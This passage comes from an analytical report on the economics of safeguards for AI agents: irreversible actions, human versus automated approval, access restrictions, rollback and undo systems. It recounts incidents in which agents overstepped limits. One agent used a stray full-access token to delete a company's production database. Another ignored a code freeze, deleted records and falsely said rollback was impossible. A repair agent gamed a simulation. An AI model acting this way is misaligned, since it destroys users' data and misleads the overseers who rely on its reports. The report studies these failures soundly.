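The irreversible share is 27 times Anthropic's figure, but the two are compatible because one counts tools and the other counts calls. Suppose an agent has five tools, for reading files, searching, editing, running tests and emailing customers. One tool in five is irreversible, yet the agent may send only one email in 100 calls. Waghmare and Sufi also start from the broadest effect a tool can have, whereas Anthropic classified what an agent was doing in a particular call. Some kinds of tools are also used more than their share of published tools would suggest. In Stein's data, software development accounts for 67% of tools but 90% of downloads.

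A company deciding which tools to withhold from an agent needs to know what share of them can take irreversible actions, since access to one such tool is enough for a disaster. The share of calls that are irreversible determines how often checks have to run, so a company needs that figure to budget for them.

The registry's labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI help. To check them, Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. Only 75 ratings matched the registry, while 67 were less reversible than the registry's label and six were more reversible. The review was not independent, because Sufi is a coauthor and, for 139 of the tools, approved ratings that an AI had proposed. The sample deliberately included every restorable and compensable tool, so the match rate of about half does not apply to the whole registry. The disagreements were about questions such as whether an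 outsider might have seen a change and who has the authority to reverse it. The answers depend on how a company uses the tool as much as on the tool itself.

### Approving each action or watching the run

Anthropic also measured how people supervise Claude Code, which at the time asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share was over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. They did so in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions, where a turn is the work Claude does between receiving an instruction and stopping. Anthropic interprets these changes as a shift from approving every step to watching the run and stepping in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also give Claude harder tasks that need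 more correction, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

A user who is monitoring Claude can undo a change to the wrong file, but can't take back an email that Claude has already sent. The move from approval to monitoring therefore makes sense for most coding work, but it doesn't show that the same people would only monitor an agent that sends payments. Anthropic did not break down the interruptions by whether the action was reversible.

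Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated pre-action check that skips edits to files inside the user's project, because the user can review them through version control, which keeps the earlier versions. Commands that reach outside the project do go through the check. The value formula predicts this pattern, with checking concentrated where the residual loss is high.

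A more basic problem with approving every action is that people stop reading the requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of them. That alone proves little, since most commands are harmless. But Anthropic also had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replace one routine request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

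Anthropic published these results to promote the automated check. The testers were not risking their own projects, so real users are presumably more careful, but they would have to be more than six times as careful to match the check.

People's own reports are more encouraging. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. These practitioners said they looked harder at actions with serious consequences and were reluctant to allow destructive ones. The vendor's experiment suggests that many people fail to do this when the dangerous request arrives among dozens of routine ones. Salerno and colleagues also cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. The participants explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overstepped its task. Policies they wrote in advance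 blocked fewer of those actions than either approving actions one by one or having a model review them.

Some users let agents act without asking for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and 80 of them (28%) involve someone who had done this. But 25% of Claude Code sessions also start with approval requests switched off, so a similar share of reports would be unsurprising even if approval made no difference. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different groups of users.

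*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that if people's attention runs out, asking them about fewer actions can be safer than asking about all of them. That favours saving human approval for irreversible actions. However, even the testers who had seen few requests missed about five dangerous commands in six, so the requests would have to look different as well as be rarer. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, which suggests that people read a request when it seems to call for a decision.

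Vendors of coding agents have mostly responded by automating approval. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have used an automated check by default. It targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and Anthropic no longer charges customers on those plans for the computing it uses. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar check, and its documentation, *Auto-review*, lists "destructive actions with significant risk of irreversible damage" among the things to block. The coding tool Cursor also has a check, which is the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* reports that Cursor's check blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats involve an interruption.

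Many developers therefore already have a pre-action check against irreversible actions, because it comes with their agent. Vendors evidently think the check is worth providing, but as with bundled evaluation software, the price of the whole product doesn't show how much customers would pay for the check alone.

### How firms keep agents away from irreversible actions

Outside coding, many teams avoid irreversible actions by limiting what the agent can do. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents, concentrating on the 86 whose systems were in production or on trial, and interviewed 20 teams with such systems. They gathered the data between April and November 2025.

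One team's agent investigates faults in live software but has read-only access, so it writes a bug report and an engineer makes the change. The same team gives its agent a simplified interface that hides the details of the production system. Three other teams let the agent make changes only in a sandbox, an isolated environment where automated rules check the work before it goes live. Another team gives the agent the same access rights as the person using it, so it can't do anything that person couldn't. Many teams release an agent to their own employees first, because errors there do less harm and experts are close at hand.

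The read-only mode and the sandbox both let a firm discard an agent's mistake, whether a bad bug report or a bad change in the sandbox, and have the agent try again. A person or a separate piece of software then takes the irreversible step. This may partly explain why Anthropic found so few irreversible calls. If an agent drafts a refund and a clerk sends it, the agent has made no irreversible call, even if the refund can't be undone.

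Most teams also limit how many steps the agent takes before a human intervenes. Of the 60 that answered the question, 68% said their agent runs at most 10 steps, and 47% said fewer than five. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed attributed this to the difficulty of the problems, the unpredictability of the agent's plans, and speed, rather than to irreversibility. A step limit mainly reduces how long an agent can build on its own mistakes. It doesn't prevent irreversible actions, since an agent can delete a database on its first step.

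Human judgment is the most common way of evaluating these agents. Of the 31 respondents who said how they evaluate them, 74% rely on people to check the output, 52% use another model as a judge and 42% use fixed rules, with 39% combining human checking and a model. With so few answers, the 74% could easily be off by 15 percentage points. It also covers checking during development as well as approval in use, so it does not show what share of agents' actions a person approves. In the interviews, 15 of the 20 teams had no formal set of test cases with known answers, which evaluation vendors help customers build.

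### Whether restrictions replace purchases or delay them

Restrictions seem to replace assurance tools. A read-only agent needs no product to stop it from deleting anything, and companies often already have the access controls that enforce the restriction. Once a team has removed an agent's power to do lasting damage, a pre-action check loses most of its value. *Measuring Agents in Production* studies engineering methods, so it does not show what the teams spent.

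Some agents could be permanently limited to drafts that a person acts on. A company loses little by having an engineer act on an agent's bug report, but it loses part of what it wanted from a payments agent if the agent can only draft payments. Pan and colleagues found teams that deliberately gave up capability to keep control. A company in that position has a reason to buy assurance later if that would let it keep control without limiting the agent.

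Human approval limits what a company will pay for an automated check. In the earlier example of the irrecoverable $2,000 payment, an automated check was worth $11.60 to a company that would otherwise have kept its clerk. If a person can review each payment for $3 and catch the same 80% of errors, the company can delegate without buying the automated check and still come out $8.60 ahead. It would then pay at most $3 for the automated check, which is what it would save on the reviewer.

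The ceiling disappears if the reviewer becomes inattentive. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the company would lose about $18 per payment if it delegated with human review. It would be better off with the clerk, and the automated check would be worth $11.60 again. Nobody has shown that payment reviewers are as inattentive as those testers, but a company won't know how attentive its own reviewers are unless it tests them with planted errors.

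At Anthropic's rate, a company whose agents make 10,000 calls a day would have about 80 irreversible actions to approve, which would take one person an hour and twenty minutes at a minute each. With a million calls a day it would have 8,000, enough to keep about 17 people busy full-time. Human approval is therefore a good substitute for assurance tools only while agents are few. Two-thirds of the teams that Pan and colleagues surveyed can tolerate responses that take minutes or longer, so the cost of reviewers is likely to become a problem for them before the delay does.

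Restrictions can also make automated checks more useful. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions by Codex, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. An automated reviewer examined the other 720 and refused seven. Codex then found a safer way to proceed in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. With the sandbox alone, users would have been asked about 720 actions rather than three, and OpenAI had found that frustrated users switch off the restrictions.

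On balance, restrictions replace assurance for agents valued for advice and drafts, and delay it for agents valued for taking action. Pan and colleagues see human involvement as a design principle that could last, and it may last where an expert has to sign off anyway. But their evidence is more than a year old and comes only from agents that reached production or a trial. It omits agents that companies judged too dangerous to deploy, which better checks might have made safe enough to use. Delayed demand also may not reach independent vendors, since the companies that make the agents are already supplying the checks.

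### Guidance that singles out irreversible actions

Cloud providers have begun to recommend human approval for irreversible actions. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, part of Amazon's design advice for customers who build agents, sorts actions by impact and reversibility. An agent may take low-risk, reversible actions on its own, and medium-risk actions as long as an operator knows about them. High-risk or irreversible actions require explicit human approval, so an irreversible action needs approval even when the stakes are modest.

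*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the major agent platforms as converging on such arrangements. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. The Singapore Consensus lists flagging irreversible actions as one form of oversight, and warns that people who see too many requests approve them without looking. Anthropic advises its customers to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even with the automated check running.

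All of this guidance is voluntary, but a company that follows it will need software as well as a human reviewer. AWS recommends software to enforce the tiers, an automated filter that removes clear violations before a person sees them, a log of who approved what and why, and an alarm for when requests pile up. It names its own products for all but the log. Guidance that calls for human review can therefore create demand for automated checking and monitoring, although AWS has a commercial interest in recommending these tools.

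The approach also depends on knowing which actions are irreversible, and it may save reviewers less work than Anthropic's 0.8% suggests. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs of an agent doing harmless benchmark tasks and counted how often a rule based on their classes would have required approval. The rule covered compensable and hard-to-recover actions as well as irreversible ones, and it treated sending data out after reading it as irreversible unless the destination was on an approved list. It would have required approval for 1,904 of 8,761 calls, or about 22%, and a cruder rule that only distinguished reading from writing would have required it for 1,895. The rule based on reversibility caught the harmful action in all 29 attacks that could be traced to a particular action, compared with 18 for the cruder rule. But that advantage disappeared when Waghmare and Sufi counted visits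 to web pages as ordinary reading instead of a possible route for leaking data.

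## Code releases that roll back and deletions that do not

Software teams don't need someone to approve every change if they can easily undo a bad one, and they knew how to do that long before agents began writing code. They keep earlier versions in version control and run automated tests on each new one. In a staged release, they give the new version to a small share of users first and compare the errors those users encounter with everyone else's. If something goes wrong, they roll back to the previous version.

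In *The Rollback Is the Product*, the software blogger paddo (2026) describes how large companies release code in stages and roll back failures. Amazon starts with one machine and takes most of a week to reach the rest. Vercel, which hosts websites, releases to 5%, 10%, 25% and then 50% of users, with six hours at each stage. Stripe released its payments software 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 releases that failed its checks. Some of these were presumably false alarms, but a false alarm only delays a release. A company that can roll back automatically can therefore use a stricter check than one that needs a person to act on every alarm.

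Staging also makes code review less valuable. Suppose an online shop takes $10,000 an hour, a bad release stops orders from every customer who gets it, and the team needs an hour to notice and roll back. A bad release loses $10,000 if it goes to everyone and $500 if it goes to 5% of customers first. If 2% of releases are bad and a review catches 80% of those, the review is worth $160 per release without staging and $8 with it.

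However, a small group of users may not reveal the fault. If the shop gets 1,000 orders an hour and a bug spoils one in 1,000, then 5% of customers will place about 300 orders in six hours, and there is only a 26% chance that any of them goes wrong. Some faults also need unusual conditions. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a fix that Microsoft made in July 2026 to the servers in front of its office software. The fix contained a bug that froze the servers only under a certain kind of load, and it stayed in service for over three months before the outage that November. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with it.

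Security fixes are harder to release in stages, because the flaw stays open while the team waits. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, reports that banks and the US National Security Agency linked outages in November 2026 to rushed fixes for flaws that AI had found. Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, also reports that some of these fixes caused system failures. AI can therefore make releases riskier even when it writes none of the code, because teams may rush to fix the flaws it finds.

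### What a rollback leaves behind

Rolling back restores the code but doesn't reverse what the code did while it was running. If a new version deletes the database column that holds customers' addresses, restoring the old version won't bring the addresses back. paddo therefore advises teams to add the new column before removing the old one, and to keep both working until they are sure. Replacing a leaked password doesn't retrieve whatever someone copied with it. Version control can even prolong the leak, since a password removed from the latest version remains in the earlier ones. After an email goes out, a team can only send a correction, and a shopper who couldn't check out may have bought from a competitor.

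Monitoring reduces some of these losses more than others. Losses from an outage grow by the hour, so an alert that shortens a six-hour outage to one hour prevents roughly five-sixths of the lost sales. An alert about a deletion helps only if it arrives while the data can still be recovered.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing. The agent destroyed the company's production data, according to founder Jer Crane's account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

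The agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning its login details were not the ones the system expected. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. In a file unrelated to its task, it found an access token, a code that lets software act on an account. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it gave full access to the account. The agent used it to send a single deletion request through Railway's API, and Railway's system deleted the volume in nine seconds without requiring confirmation. The volume turned out to hold the live database, and deleting it also deleted the backups.

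When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also listed the rules it had broken, including one against unrequested destructive commands. A model writes such an account after it acts, so the account is weak evidence of what happened inside the model at the time.

Crane contacted Railway's executives within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. The newest backup he could use was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails as customers arrived to collect their cars.

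*'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that the data came back on Sunday. Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, said the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch, so most of the delay came before the right person at Railway got involved. The recovery was apparently complete, as Tom's Hardware also reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

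In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the data survived because the company keeps separate disaster backups offsite, and that the API deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. But in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee had told another customer asking about a volume deleted on April 13 that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. The employee said the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made on Railway's website. Perhaps Crane's post, which drew millions of views, got him help that an ordinary support request would not have.

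Neither company put a dollar figure on the damage. Crane expected to spend weeks reconciling his billing records with the restored database, but he wrote that before Railway recovered the rest of the data. The recovery presumably spared him much of that work, though he had already lost the Saturday. If 100 rental firms each spent ten hours on emergency work at $30 an hour, the labour alone would cost $30,000.

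### The Replit deletion

A similar case in July 2025 involved Replit, a service that builds apps from plain-language instructions. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, had spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent. The app used the same database for development and live use. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent kept making them despite eleven warnings in capital letters. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

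The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and it worked, according to his post reproduced by LatestLY. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a claim from the agent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, offered him a refund, according to SFist (2025).

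In both cases, people believed for a time that they had lost data they could recover. Crane had made the opposite mistake before the deletion. "I thought we were protected," he told ABC News. A customer who trusts the backups has little reason to pay for a check on deletions, even if the backups would be deleted along with the data. Purchases will therefore depend on how reversible customers think an action is, even when they are wrong.

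### Outages at Amazon

Amazon disputes how far AI was responsible for two sets of outages. In February 2026, Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had let its coding agent Kiro change a system that customers use to track their costs. The agent chose to delete and recreate the environment, and the service was down for 13 hours. Amazon blamed misconfigured access permissions, which it said could have caused the same problem with any tool. It added that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries.

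Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week in March, including one that locked shoppers out of checkout for six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, recounts a Financial Times report that an internal document had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but that someone later deleted the reference. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that in that case an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. It said that none involved AI-written code, but that its systems had let the engineer's error spread further than it should have.

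### Which purchases would have helped

The table gives the likely effect of six measures, inferred from the accounts above. The last column covers the retail incident in which Amazon acknowledges that AI advice played a part.

| Measure | PocketOS | Replit | Amazon retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower access | Prevents the loss if the token works only in staging | Prevents the loss if the agent can't reach live data | Limits how far the error spreads |
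| Delayed deletion | Makes recovery quick | Little effect, since rollback worked | No effect |
| Separate backups | Limit the loss to data added since the last backup | Useful only if rollback fails | No effect |
| Prior evaluation | Might reveal that the agent uses stray tokens | Might well reveal that the agent ignores a freeze | Might reveal reliance on outdated documents |
| Live monitoring | Too late | Could stop the agent after an earlier violation | Shortens the outage |
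| Interpretability | Speculative | Speculative | Speculative |

Limiting tokens by project and environment may not fully solve PocketOS's problem. Crane complained that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab writes that customers could already limit a token to one project and one environment, though the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice clear. But a company may need a token for the live environment to manage its live service's web addresses, and that token might still be able to delete the live volume. Crane also wanted tokens limited to particular operations, which would allow a token to manage web addresses without being able to delete volumes.

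Delayed deletion is cheap. Keeping a $50-a-month volume for 48 hours after someone deletes it costs about $3.30. If a mistaken deletion would cost $30,000, the delay pays for itself even if only one deletion in 9,000 is a mistake. With that delay, PocketOS would have lost perhaps an hour of service, and a check before the deletion would have been worth only what that hour cost. The delay wouldn't help if an agent overwrote records inside a database and left the volume in place. Recovering those records takes a stored history or a separate backup.

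Separate backups also protect against errors that don't involve AI. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes a $124 billion fund that would have lost everything it stored with Google Cloud without a backup at another company.

Whether evaluation would have helped is harder to judge. By Crane's account, Cooper's first reply to him included "We have evals for this", so some testing evidently was done but did not prevent the deletion. A useful test would have had to leave a token with excessive permissions where the agent could find it and check whether the agent used it. Replit's agent would have been easier to test, since a tester only had to declare a freeze and see whether the agent obeyed it. Monitoring might also have prevented Replit's deletion, if some of the forbidden changes came before it and an alert had led someone to switch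 the agent off.

A working pre-action check could have blocked either deletion. Crane notes that Cursor's documentation already promised protection against commands that could destroy live systems, but the command went through. An interpretability tool might have shown that the agent was unsure which environment it was about to change, which would be better evidence than a confession. To prevent the deletion, the tool would also have had to stop the request before it reached Railway.

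### What the companies changed

Railway now delays deletions through its API by 48 hours, as it already did on its website, and delays the deletion of backups too. It also said it would make clearer what each token can do. Replit began separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback, gave its agent access to the recovery documentation and announced a mode in which the agent can only plan. After the Kiro outage, Amazon required a second person to review access to live systems. Roytburg reports that Amazon promised "controlled friction" for changes to critical parts of the shop in internal documents from March, but Amazon denies that it introduced new approval rules for engineers who use AI.

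These are mostly restrictions and ways to undo mistakes, and none of the companies' accounts mentions buying an outside assurance product. Crane similarly wanted confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, narrower tokens, backups stored elsewhere, published recovery times and safeguards that don't depend on the model obeying its instructions. The confirmation is a pre-action check, but he expected his vendors to provide it. SaaStr did call for live monitoring of agents and full records of their actions, but that doesn't show how much it would pay for them.

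Customers pay for longer recovery windows. Replit lets them restore a live database to any second of the past seven days. Customers on its more expensive plans can extend this to 28 days, and the extra history counts towards their storage bill. At least one Railway user added a safeguard on top of the standard backups after the PocketOS deletion. They said so in reply to sungkhum, who had asked about Railway's plans in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*.

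According to paddo, Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about Claude Code in early 2026 to three changes, and its tests had not shown the problem. Anthropic could reverse the changes, but it took weeks to find them. It promised broader evaluations, longer trial periods and gradual releases. Evaluation made sense because Anthropic had trouble noticing the fault, whereas PocketOS noticed its fault almost immediately and needed a way to recover the lost data.

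Railway's change also comes close to the ideal test of whether irreversibility drives demand. Deletions through the API had been permanent, as far as customers knew, and became recoverable for 48 hours, while the stakes stayed the same. Customers who delete through the API should have less reason to buy checks on deletions, but the PocketOS story may have frightened them into buying more. Customers who delete only through the website read the same story but already had the 48 hours, so comparing the two groups' purchases would help separate the effect of recoverability from the effect of the scare.

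### Code review, monitoring and the volume of AI-written code

Vendors' surveys suggest that AI-written code causes many incidents, but they don't show how many are irreversible. Undo, which sells debugging software, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies in July and August 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *AI code causes real world production outages* that 81% said their organisation had experienced an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. A large company that writes much of its code with AI could link many of its ordinary incidents to these tools, and the 81% doesn't distinguish a brief outage from lost data. New Relic, which sells monitoring, surveyed 200 engineering leaders in June. Paddo reports that 78% saw more incidents traceable to AI-written code, even though 94% rated such code better than human work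 when they reviewed it.

The Undo survey also found that engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code, and that 35% of AI-generated code goes live before the team fully understands it. These findings give companies a reason to buy review and debugging tools even if they can roll back every release, because a rollback does not recover the time engineers spend finding a fault.

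Code review does not seem to be keeping up. Faros AI, which measures engineering work, found in the records of 22,000 developers that changes merged without any review had risen by 31.3%. Some teams may be relying on rollback, and others may have too much to read. Vendors may find the overwhelmed teams eager for a review tool, but teams that trust their rollback may not want one.

Sales of review and monitoring tools could also grow just because there is more code. Vercel said in June 2026 that agents triggered more than half of its roughly six million daily deployments, compared with under 3% six months earlier. If people made as many deployments as before, the total must have roughly doubled. Many deployments are previews that never reach the public, but a vendor that charges for each one it checks would double its sales even if no customer became more worried about irreversible damage.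 Spending per change would be better evidence of that concern, particularly if companies pay more to check a change that deletes stored data than one of similar importance that they can roll back.

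## Undo systems for agents

Railway and Replit responded to their deletions mainly by making mistakes easier to undo. Any company that uses agents can do the same, and the better its undo system works, the less loss an assurance tool can prevent.

### Saved states, transactions and compensating actions

The simplest undo system saves the prior state. It copies a file before the agent edits it and puts the copy back if the edit was a mistake. This works only if the system saved everything the agent changed and still has permission to write it back.

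A transaction groups several steps so that either all of them take effect or none does. The system records the starting state, runs the steps and tests the result. If the result passes, the transaction commits and the changes stay; otherwise, it aborts and the system restores the starting state. So if a crash interrupts a bank's transfer between two of its own accounts, both balances stay as they were before the transfer.

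A transaction needs control over everything its steps touch. An agent booking a trip deals with an airline, a hotel and a card company, none of which will freeze its records while the others decide. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga for such jobs in 1987. Each step takes effect at once, and the designer pairs it with a compensating action, such as a cancellation for a booking. If the fourth step fails, the system compensates for the third, then the second, then the first. It works backwards because later steps often depend on earlier ones. For example, a refund may need the number of a booking that still exists.

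### A booking, a charge and an email

Suppose an agent reserves a hotel room, charges the customer's card $400 and emails a confirmation. The compensating actions are to cancel the room, refund the card and send a correction.

| What goes wrong | What the system can do | What the mistake still costs |
|---|---|---|
| The bank declines the card | Cancel the room | Nothing |
| The agent books the wrong date, and someone notices before the hotel's cancellation deadline | Send a correction, refund the card, cancel the room | Perhaps a card fee |
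| Someone notices after the deadline | Send a correction and refund the card, but the hotel still bills for the room | Up to $400 |
| The customer has already bought a non-refundable flight for the wrong date | Any of the above | The flight as well |

The undo starts automatically when the bank declines the card, because the software reports a failure. But if the agent books the wrong date, every step succeeds, so the undo doesn't start until a person or a monitoring tool detects the mistake. Holding the email for half an hour would give someone time to check the booking before the customer acts on it.

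The card company might also charge the card, but its reply might not reach the agent. If the agent tries again, it may charge the customer twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 workflows in which a change took effect but the confirmation never arrived. Agents that simply tried again duplicated the change in 53% of trials. The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when the agent repeats a request, so the server can recognise and ignore the repeat. Keys cut duplicates from 60% to zero for a subscription renewal and from 35% to zero for a wire transfer.

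However, the servers recognised keys in only three of the 12 workflows, and the overall duplicate rate with keys was still 45%. Keeping a log on the agent's side barely helped, with a duplicate rate of 52%, because the log couldn't show whether the server had made the change. A company therefore can't always buy an undo system from a software vendor, and the bank, hotel or airline may have to provide it.

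### The agent's state and the state of the world

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides what an undo system has to restore into the agent's own state and the state of the world. The agent's state is its instructions, notes and results so far, which software can always return to an earlier point. The state of the world is whatever the agent has changed outside itself, which software can restore only sometimes. Restoring just the agent's state can make things worse. If the system returns a booking agent to a point before it made a $400 charge, the agent has no record of the charge and may make it again.

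Zhai and colleagues conclude that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". If a user changes a request after the agent has taken a compensable step that conflicts with it, compensation will take time, money or other resources, however capable the agent is. If the step was irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy the new request. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it matters in practice. A better model may make fewer mistakes, but it can't unsend an email. To make mistakes easier to undo, a company has to change the agent's tools or have the agent take irreversible steps later.

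Zhai and colleagues also tested how far back an agent should go when a user changes a request partway through a simulated task, such as planning a trip. One system went back to just before the earliest conflicting step that it could not exactly undo, and replanned from there. Another undid everything and started over. The selective system's results scored about the same as the full restart's (3.07 and 3.17 out of 5), but it discarded only 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41. It used about 17% more tokens (the units of text that models process) but needed fewer undo actions, 0.78 per run compared with 3.44. If each undo action cost $20, that would be about $16 per run compared with $69.

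### Undo lets an agent try again

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses transactions to let agents repair faults in cloud services. One agent detects a fault, another diagnoses it, a third attempts a repair of up to 20 commands, and a fourth undoes failed repairs. Before each attempt, the system records the current state and a severity score, which is a weighted sum of alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. If the score has not risen after the attempt, the system keeps the repair. Otherwise, the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest.

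The score may rise during a repair. In one example, taking a service offline to patch it raises the score from 15 to 22 before the patch lowers it to 11, so STRATUS keeps the repair. If a bad patch instead leaves the score at 30, the undo agent restores the state that scored 15. STRATUS refuses commands that it can't undo or replaces them with ones it can, such as moving a file to a backup volume rather than deleting it.

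Chen and colleagues measured what undo contributed by removing it, using 13 repair problems.

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Several attempts without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Several attempts with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Retrying helped little unless the system first cleaned up after the failed attempts. These results come from GPT-4o, an old model, and undo would help less with a model that usually got the repair right the first time. On a second set of problems, STRATUS solved 9 of 18. In eight problems, though, it exploited the simulation by restarting a component to clear the fault, which often wouldn't work on a real fault.

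STRATUS also needs monitoring, because it uses the severity score to determine whether to keep a repair. If a repair deleted customer records that no alert covered, the score might fall and STRATUS would keep the repair. Undo doesn't reverse the effects on customers who were using the service while the score was at 30. It also allows more attempts, each of which needs monitoring. STRATUS tried again at least once in more than 80% of the problems, and at least five times in more than 30%. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on reliability, recommends both making agents' actions reversible and verifying them against the live system, though the only support it cites for reversibility is STRATUS.

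### Cancelling completed steps

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of agents. Its example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a $5,000 budget, with five bookings made in order: the flight out, a Berlin hotel, a train, a Cologne hotel and the flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, a plain saga would cancel the train, the Berlin hotel and the flight out, incurring any fees. SagaLLM records which bookings depend on which, so it can replan only the affected part. It also stores confirmation numbers, prices and cancellation deadlines outside the model, which may not recall them accurately in a long conversation.

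In SagaLLM, separate agents check each step against the requirements, and a failed check triggers the compensating actions. SagaLLM has assurance built in because the undo needs a trigger.

Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on scheduling puzzles, without having it book anything. In one, a family has to get everyone home for Thanksgiving dinner while someone watches the oven. When a flight ran three hours late, Claude 3.7 produced a new schedule that left the turkey unattended. In another, an accident tripled travel times to and from an airport. Without SagaLLM, three of four models mishandled the accident, and the fourth found a workable but crude plan. Chang and Geng report that SagaLLM handled it correctly, but they give no success rates. Rescheduling a car trip that nobody has taken is free, unlike cancelling a flight, so the tests support SagaLLM's checks and record-keeping more than its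 compensating actions.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho et al., 2026) tested a simplified version of the same approach on customer service tasks. It improved the average score in 7 of 18 combinations of model and task type. The paper's own system, which blocks an action unless it finds a good enough way to undo it, improved the score in 8 but often made stronger models worse. On retail tasks, one model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213 out of 1. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so the blocking may still have been worthwhile in some cases. But a company that allows only reversible actions can lose much of the work it wanted from the agent, so it may prefer to buy a check for irreversible actions.

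### When an undo erases later work

An undo can also cause damage. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of removing an edit that an agent's tool had made to a file. In some of the tests, a simulated colleague edited the same file before the removal.

| Method | No later edit | Colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague edited the same line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put back the saved copy | Works | Erases the colleague's work | Erases the colleague's work |
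| Put it back only if nobody has changed the file since | Works | Leaves the file for a person to sort out | Leaves the file for a person to sort out |
| Merge the versions | Works | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's | Leaves the file for a person to sort out |

They found similar problems in Git, the most widely used version control system. Its documented way to undo a commit, or saved set of changes, is a soft reset, which worked in ordinary cases. But when the agent had committed partway through merging two lines of work, the reset restored the files but lost the record that a merge was under way. When a colleague had committed after the agent, the same command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

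In a database, undoing an agent's creation of a table by deleting the table also deleted a row that someone had since added to it. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so a test that only compared the two states would have passed. Reversing a changed value was safer because the system restored the saved value only if nobody had changed that row in the meantime.

These were small tests on made-up data, chosen to probe particular claims about recovery, so they show ways undo can fail but not how often it does. They suggest that a saved copy can become unsafe to restore before the system stops keeping it. A system may keep a copy for 48 hours, but on a busy shared file the copy may be safe to restore for only a few minutes.

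Saving prior states also did little to reduce the need for approval. Waghmare and Sufi replayed the harmless agent runs again, this time assuming that the system saved certain files before the agent added to them, and only one of the 1,904 approvals became unnecessary. Saving a wider range of states would presumably help more.

### Undo products

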